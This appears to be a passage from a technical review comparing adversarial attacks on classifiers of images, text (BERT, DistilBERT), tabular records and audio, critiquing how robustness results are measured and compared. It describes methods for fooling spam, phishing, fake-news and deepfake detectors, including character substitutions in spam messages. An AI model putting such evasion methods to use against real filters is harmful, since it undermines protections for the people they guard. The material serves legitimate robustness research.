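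*Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Waghela, Sen and Rakshit, 2024) reports that adding PGD to BERT-Attack lowers accuracy from 11.4% to 8.2% on IMDB and from 10.6% to 7.4% on news topics. These gains are hard to interpret because the paper gives neither ε nor the number of steps, and its formula adds the sign of the gradient to the input tokens, whose ID numbers are only labels. It also proposes using ResNet, an image network, to keep the text inconspicuous.

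### Training against word changes

Hou and colleagues trained BERT classifiers against several attacks and tested them on SST-2. The figures are accuracies over all test sentences.

| Training | Unmodified | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| FreeLB (embeddings) | 93.5% | 7.3% | 26.2% | 14.7% | 18.8% |
| On TextFooler examples | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
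| On TextGrad examples | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

BAE also takes its replacements from a masked language model, and *destroR* (2025) calls it and TextFooler standard baselines. Training on embeddings with FreeLB barely helped against TextGrad. The other two training methods each worked best against the attack used in training, which is a milder form of the problem with FGSM-trained image models. TextGrad is the strongest of the four attacks on the ordinary classifier but the weakest on the classifier trained against it. That classifier's accuracy is 50.6% under TextGrad but 27.6% under BERT-Attack, so its accuracy under the four attacks combined is at most 27.6%.

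Hou and colleagues average these four results with that of a fifth test and report 41.3% for this classifier, which overstates its robustness. Training on TextGrad examples still beats the other methods in the table when each is judged by its worst result, but it lowers clean accuracy by almost 13 points.

### Edits that change the right answer

With word attacks, robust accuracy is no longer an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack can be counted as successful when the classifier has made no real error. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one and the classifier changes its answer, the classifier is right, but the change is still counted as a successful attack. Robust accuracy on text can therefore be too high, because the search missed edits that would have fooled the classifier, or too low, because some of the counted successes weren't valid.

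Invalid successes, in which the attack changes the meaning of the text, are common. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler had changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". One of the GBDA successes that Guo and colleagues list changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", which removed the contradiction that the model was supposed to detect.

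Hou and colleagues asked four people to label 100 SST-2 sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully. Their labels matched the original ones for 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.8% of BAE's. SST-2 has two classes, so the annotators agreed with the classifier's changed prediction more often than with the original label. If the same share held for all of TextGrad's successes, counting only those that kept the original label would lower its success rate on BERT from 94% to about 41%.

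In a similar test by Yuan and colleagues, people gave the expected label to 92% of original sentences, 68% of those produced by T-PGD and 48% of those produced by BERT-Attack, which is no better than chance. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes reporting a "real" success rate that counts only texts whose meaning people judge intact.

Changing characters preserves a text's meaning for human readers better than replacing words, because readers can usually recover a misspelt word but have nothing from which to recover a replaced one. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to sort news articles by topic, their median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on articles that had been altered with HotFlip to fool the network.

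Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for human judges. TextFooler checks every replacement with one, but when Morris and colleagues asked people whether its changes preserved the meaning, the average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". *WADBERT* notes that a high similarity score doesn't show that an altered web request still has valid syntax or works as an attack.

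Stricter limits on changes to the text remove many invalid texts, but also most of the successful attacks. When Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Ebrahimi and colleagues had earlier found a similarly low success rate when HotFlip changed words under strict limits. They allowed one or two flips, required replacements to be close in similarity and the same part of speech, and ruled out common function words and other forms of the same word. HotFlip then fooled a small sentiment classifier on 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The later test that gave 56% used a different model and looser limits.

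Differences in these limits can also reverse a comparison between search methods. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than an earlier paper had reported for a genetic algorithm attack. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often.

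## Comparing results across images, text, tabular data and sound

Researchers sometimes attack classifiers of two kinds of input and conclude that one kind is more robust. *Evasion Attacks* compares the MNIST network described earlier with a spam filter and concludes that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of input. That may be true, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show it.

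### A digit classifier and a spam filter

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 5,574 text messages labelled as spam or legitimate. The resulting spam filter was 98.75% accurate on 558 test messages, about the same as the MNIST network. It caught 66 of the 71 spam messages and wrongly flagged two of the 487 legitimate ones.

They then made a fixed sequence of edits to a few spam messages. They replaced some letters with similar-looking characters, turning "URGENT" into "URG3NT", then added stray spaces, then appended a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The spam probability stayed high for most of the displayed messages, and none changed from spam to ham.

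| | Digit classifier | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | All weights and gradients | None used |
| Search | One gradient (FGSM) or 20 (PGD) per image | Preset edits |
| Inputs attacked | 10,000 | A few |
| Limit on changes | ε for every pixel | No numerical limit |
| Model | Small network trained from scratch | Pretrained transformer |
| What counts as success | Any of nine wrong digits | Spam classified as ham |

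The most important difference is that the text edits were made without searching for the filter's weaknesses. The closest equivalent for images would be random noise, which barely affected the logistic regression model in the earlier example. Text classifiers also do badly when the attacker searches for effective edits. For example, TextFooler left BERT classifiers with less than 20% accuracy.

A few messages are also too small a sample to estimate a success rate. If the edits fooled the filter on half of all spam, they would still fail on four messages in a row one time in 16.

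One of the displayed messages suggests that the filter is fragile. The filter gave this spam message a spam probability near 0 before any edits and near 1 after a few character substitutions. The edits corrected the filter's mistake, so this wasn't a successful evasion, but a search that started from the detected version could have found the undetected one.

Hummel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They note that MNIST is a simplified benchmark, that the text dataset is small and its messages short, and that they specified only a few edits by hand. They left out automated search to keep the project educational and avoid giving guidance on evading real filters. They say their result doesn't imply that transformer spam filters are broadly robust, and they propose testing more messages and counting how many answers change. The experiment shows only that this filter tolerated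 these edits on these messages, which is much narrower than their general claim about input types.

### What a fair comparison has to match

A researcher has to match the attacker's knowledge, the search effort, the size of the permitted change, the model and the task before attributing a difference in results to the input type.

A fair comparison between input types uses the strongest known attack for each, given the same access to the classifier, even if the algorithms differ. An attacker with full access to an image classifier would normally follow gradients. With the same access to a text classifier, trying replacements can work better, as it did when compared with the gradient-based attack HotFlip on a short list of candidates.

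Effort is harder to match, because equal computing time can favour one method. *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (2020) gave several attacks 0.065 seconds to make a sound classifier choose a particular wrong class. FGSM succeeded 11.89% of the time on spoken commands and 1.65% on speaker recognition, while PGD succeeded 11.96% and 0.96% of the time. These rates reflect the short time limit and don't measure how vulnerable the classifiers are. The paper's own method, which trains a generator in advance, succeeded more than 97% of the time on both tasks within the same limit. A comparison of input types should run each attack until more steps and restarts stop helping.

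The budgets also need to be comparable, and equal numbers don't guarantee equally large changes. *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its results with an image attack and a text attack that both have a strength of 0.1. For the image, 0.1 is the largest change in a pixel's value. For the text, it is the probability of replacing each character with a similar-looking one.

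Researchers could instead show volunteers original and altered inputs, and choose perturbation budgets at which people notice the changes equally often for each input type. The volunteers should also label the altered inputs, since a text edit can be hard to notice and still change the right answer. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) measures text changes by the share of altered characters. This is easy to compute but is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, because deleting "not" from a long review can change its meaning while altering very few characters.

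Even with matched attacks, the models and tasks can differ. An attacker can fool a ten-class digit classifier with any of nine wrong labels, while a spammer needs spam to be classified as legitimate. Pretraining, the number of training examples and the typical margin between the top two scores can also affect robustness, whatever the input type.

### Images and text in one system

Some systems take an image and a text together, so researchers can attack either input while keeping the task and the final decision the same. Chen and colleagues did this in 2022 with five detectors of fake news on social media. They attacked the images with FGSM at ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and with 50-step PGD. For English posts, they attacked the text with HotFlip, which could change up to 10% of the characters, and with VIPER, which replaced each character with a similar-looking one with probability 0.4.

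FGSM on the images reduced the accuracy of all five detectors to about 30%, while the text attacks lowered it by no more than 10%. The image changes were invisible to people, according to Chen and colleagues, but readers could easily spot the altered text. This is better evidence than the spam experiment that images can be more vulnerable than text, because the image attack reduced accuracy more with a less visible change.

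The comparison still isn't equal. VIPER picks its replacements without using the detector, so only HotFlip had the same kind of access to it as the image attacks. All five detectors also processed images with the same pretrained network, VGG19, but used four different designs for text. The results may therefore reflect VGG19 more than images in general.

Accuracy under FGSM stayed near 30% at all three values of ε, even though the largest was ten times the smallest. FGSM is therefore probably missing adversarial examples, and the detectors may be even more vulnerable through images than these results suggest. Shrinking the attacked images to 224 by 224 pixels restored much of the lost accuracy, but this doesn't show that resizing is a reliable defence, because an attacker who knew about it could include it in the gradient computation.

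Another problem is that a detector may rely more on one input than another. If it almost ignores the text, no change to the text will fool it, however fragile text classifiers are in general. Replacing the text with an unrelated post would help test this. If accuracy barely falls, the detector makes little use of the text. The five detectors did differ in how much they depended on text, and only two were sensitive to text attacks, even though the input type was the same.

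*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) found a similar gap between images and text in models that place images, text and sound in a shared embedding space. Its text attack, BERT-Attack with a limit of 10% of tokens, succeeded noticeably less often than its image attacks. The paper attributes this to the attacker having fewer ways to move the text's embedding towards a chosen target when it can only swap whole tokens. That is plausible, but BERT-Attack was designed to cause any wrong answer, so a text attack designed to reach a chosen target might have done better.

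*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) criticises attacks that perturb every input equally, because this assumes that each input contributes equally to the decision and to the system's vulnerability. It also notes that most work still concerns image-text pairs.

Models can differ a lot in robustness even when the input type and the attack stay the same. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) applied PGD to the images given to two models that answer questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision started with lower accuracy than LLaVA-1.5 but lost less of it, particularly at larger perturbation budgets, perhaps partly because it had less to lose. In the text experiments of *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, GPT-4o changed more than 30% of its responses under each of three kinds of edit,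 while Gemini 2.0 Flash changed the fewest. Both received the same edits, but these are older models, and a changed response isn't always a wrong one.

### Tabular data and the missing gap

Tabular data consists of records with named fields, such as age, income and occupation. FGSM and PGD often give almost the same result on classifiers of such records. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested both attacks on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could change six numerical fields by up to ε standard deviations each. PGD took ten steps of ε/5 from one random start.

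Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. They also report AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen lower earner. The table gives results for models trained without adversarial examples.

| Model and attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | AUC at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, FGSM | 73.08% | 68.82% | 64.12% | 0.7580 |
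| Logistic regression, PGD | 73.08% | 68.82% | 64.12% | 0.7580 |
| Small neural network, FGSM | 73.78% | 68.59% | 62.77% | 0.7321 |
| Small neural network, PGD | 73.77% | 68.58% | 62.75% | 0.7314 |

FGSM and PGD give identical figures for logistic regression because FGSM already finds the most damaging change allowed within ε on that model. PGD's ten steps add up to 2ε, enough to reach the same altered record from any random start, so the scores and the AUC must match.

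The neural network has only one hidden layer of 64 units, and the attacker can change only six of its 102 inputs, each by a small amount, so the loss is probably close to linear within that range even though the network isn't linear. The agreement doesn't prove that either attack finds the worst case, but this is much easier to check than on images. An $L_\infty$ ball in six dimensions has only 64 corners, so an evaluator could try them all, whereas for an MNIST image there are $2^{784}$.

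*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar agreement on a wider range of data. It tests FGSM, BIM and PGD on logistic regression and three kinds of neural network, using eleven datasets. On four of the purely numerical datasets, the three attacks had nearly identical success curves.

Their PGD may have been too weak to show a gap, though. It took ten steps of ε/10, so it could move each feature by at most ε, but a feature may need to move up to 2ε from a random start. On a linear model, ignoring limits on the range of each field, half the features would start on the wrong side of their original value and stop short of the ε limit. The average feature would end 0.75ε from its original value, compared with ε under FGSM. A longer PGD run might therefore have beaten FGSM on the neural networks.

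The benchmark's success rate also counts records that the model got wrong before the attack. Logistic regression was 63.7% accurate on one of these datasets, so its "success rate" started at about 36%. Every curve includes the same initial errors, so the gaps between attacks in percentage points don't change, but the relative differences look smaller.

### When PGD looks weaker on security data

In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) found that FGSM appeared stronger than PGD. They trained small neural networks to recognise phishing websites from 30 features and malicious network traffic from 42. The phishing model's accuracy fell from about 91% without an attack to 30% under FGSM and 72% under PGD, both at ε = 0.3.

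PGD took ten steps of 0.01, as in the network-intrusion experiment described earlier. These add up to only 0.10, and the traffic results also suggest that PGD made little use of larger budgets. The traffic model was 74% accurate without an attack and 73% accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.1. If PGD never moved inputs much further than 0.10, the model's accuracy under PGD should have stayed near 73% at every larger budget. Its average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 was 73.3% under PGD and 69.2% under FGSM.

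They also trained the traffic model on FGSM examples and reported a large gain in robustness. The trained model was 73% accurate on unmodified data, but its average accuracy across the same budgets was 78% under FGSM and 92% under PGD. An attack that only causes errors can't produce an average above the clean accuracy. Either the attacks corrected many of the model's answers, perhaps through label leaking, or the evaluation contained a mistake. Either way, the figures aren't evidence that the training made the model robust.

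### Records that could not exist

Small changes to pixel values still leave a valid image, but small changes to the numbers in a tabular record may leave one that couldn't describe a real person. Models usually receive a category such as marital status as a one-hot vector, which is also how HotFlip's target model receives its tokens. At ε = 0.3, FGSM could change (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which doesn't represent any marital status. Choosing the largest entry restores the original category whenever ε is below 0.5, because the original entry stays above 0.5 and the others stay below it. As with word embeddings, an attack may succeed on the encoded input but fail once that input is converted back.

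Other fields must be whole numbers or agree with one another. The Adult dataset records education twice, as a category and as a number. Rivas and Frank keep all categories fixed, which avoids fractional categories, but they point out that the education number can then change while the category stays the same. Another of their six adjustable fields is a sampling weight assigned by the census, which a person filling in a form couldn't change. They therefore describe their results as robustness in feature space and make no claim about realistic attacks.

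An attack that produces invalid records can make a classifier look less robust than it is, because some of the counted successes couldn't occur. Keeping every categorical feature fixed can have the opposite effect if a real attacker could change some of them, for example by giving a different occupation.

The benchmark by He and colleagues indicates how unrealistic the altered records can be. They measured each record's distance from the rest of the data, accounting for correlations between fields, and marked the most distant ones as outliers. On Adult, nearly 100% of the records produced by FGSM, BIM and PGD were outliers, compared with between 14% and 46% for two attacks designed to find small L2 changes. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) also found that FGSM moved Adult records visibly away from the original distribution, and attributed this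 to norm budgets that ignore the correlations between fields and the boundaries between categories.

However, the outlier rates depend on a large perturbation limit. He et al. rescaled each numerical field to run from 0 to 1 and used ε = 0.3 for this test, so the attacker could change a field by up to 30% of its range. Ages in the Adult dataset run from 17 to 90, so an age could change by about 22 years. Rivas and Frank also used ε = 0.3 but measured it in standard deviations, which limits the change in age to about four years.

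He and colleagues also report that PGD changed about half of the one-hot entries in all their models, while FGSM and BIM changed almost none in the neural networks. They suggest that PGD's projection helps it navigate categories. The random start is a simpler explanation. It adds a positive or negative number to every entry, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 cancels about half of these changes. The other half would remain even if the gradient were zero.

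*CaFA* (2025) adapts PGD to tabular models and requires the altered records to satisfy the database's constraints. According to the review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), researchers now usually build gradient-based tabular attacks by adding such constraints to image attacks. A fair comparison with images should use an attack of this kind, because the constraints are part of what makes attacking tabular models different.

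### Sound

A digital recording is a list of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly, as with pixels in an image. Many sound classifiers first convert the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy it contains at each pitch and moment. If that conversion is differentiable, an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the recording itself and apply FGSM or PGD to it directly.

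Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, tested FGSM and 100-step PGD at ε = 0.002 on a network that identified which of 251 people was speaking. PGD's steps of ε/5 add up to 20ε, so the total length of its steps couldn't have limited the attack. The strongest attacks in the study reduced accuracy from 94% to 0%, so a continuous input other than an image can be just as vulnerable.

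An L∞ limit doesn't measure how audible a change is, since the same noise is easier to hear in a quiet recording than in a loud one. Researchers therefore often report the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The attacks by Jati and colleagues had a ratio of about 30 decibels, so the speech had about 1,000 times the power of the noise. For another speaker classifier, *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports 316 successful attacks at 60 decibels, 1,738 at 50 and 3,475 at 40. These are counts rather than rates, but they show how strongly the result can depend on the amount of noise allowed.

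Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared six synthetic-voice detectors that process raw audio with six that process spectrograms. The table gives average AUC, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing and a lower value means the detector tends to rank real and fake recordings the wrong way round.

| Change to the recording | Raw-audio detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
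|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Coarser rounding of the sound values | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |

PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the raw-audio detectors but no more to the spectrogram detectors. The budgets differed, with ε ranging from 0.001 to 0.2 for FGSM and from 0.003 to 0.06 for PGD. PGD was stronger on raw audio despite its lower maximum, which suggests that the repeated steps helped. The spectrogram result is harder to interpret, because PGD might have done better with FGSM's larger budgets. The detectors also differ in architecture, so the form of the input may not explain the difference between the raw-audio and spectrogram results.

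Random noise and coarser rounding, which don't use gradients, reduced both groups of sound detectors to roughly chance level. Preset edits to a few spam messages had almost no effect on DistilBERT. The sound detectors may have relied on faint traces of synthesis that any noise would hide, so these two experiments alone don't show that sound is more fragile than text.

### Which differences come from the input

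The input type determines which changes an attacker can make, which ones people notice, and which ones alter the correct answer. A pixel or sound value can change by a tiny amount, but a word or a marital status can only be replaced with another. Tabular data contain both kinds of value, sometimes in the same record.

The gap between FGSM and PGD depends mainly on the model and the perturbation budget. FGSM was exact for logistic regression, both on handwritten 3s and 7s and on census records. The two attacks differed by only 0.09 points on the ordinary MNIST network at ε = 0.02, and by 0.02 points on the census neural network at ε = 0.3. Tabular studies often use small models with few adjustable features, which may explain why one step often seems to be enough. A large transformer on the same data could behave differently.

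Training can affect a classifier's accuracy under attack more than the input type, attack or test budget does. Rivas and Frank trained the same small neural network on the same census data in three ways and attacked each version with PGD at ε = 0.3. Balanced accuracy was 62.75% after ordinary training, 74.20% after training on new PGD examples generated against the current model, and 4.45% after training on a fixed set of PGD examples generated against an older model.

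The best evidence for a difference between images and text comes from systems that accept both, although the attacks on the two inputs differed and the systems may have relied more on one input. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same message as typed text and as a picture of that text. The researcher would first check that the model classifies both forms equally well, then limit the changes so that people notice them equally often in both forms, and run the strongest known attack on each.
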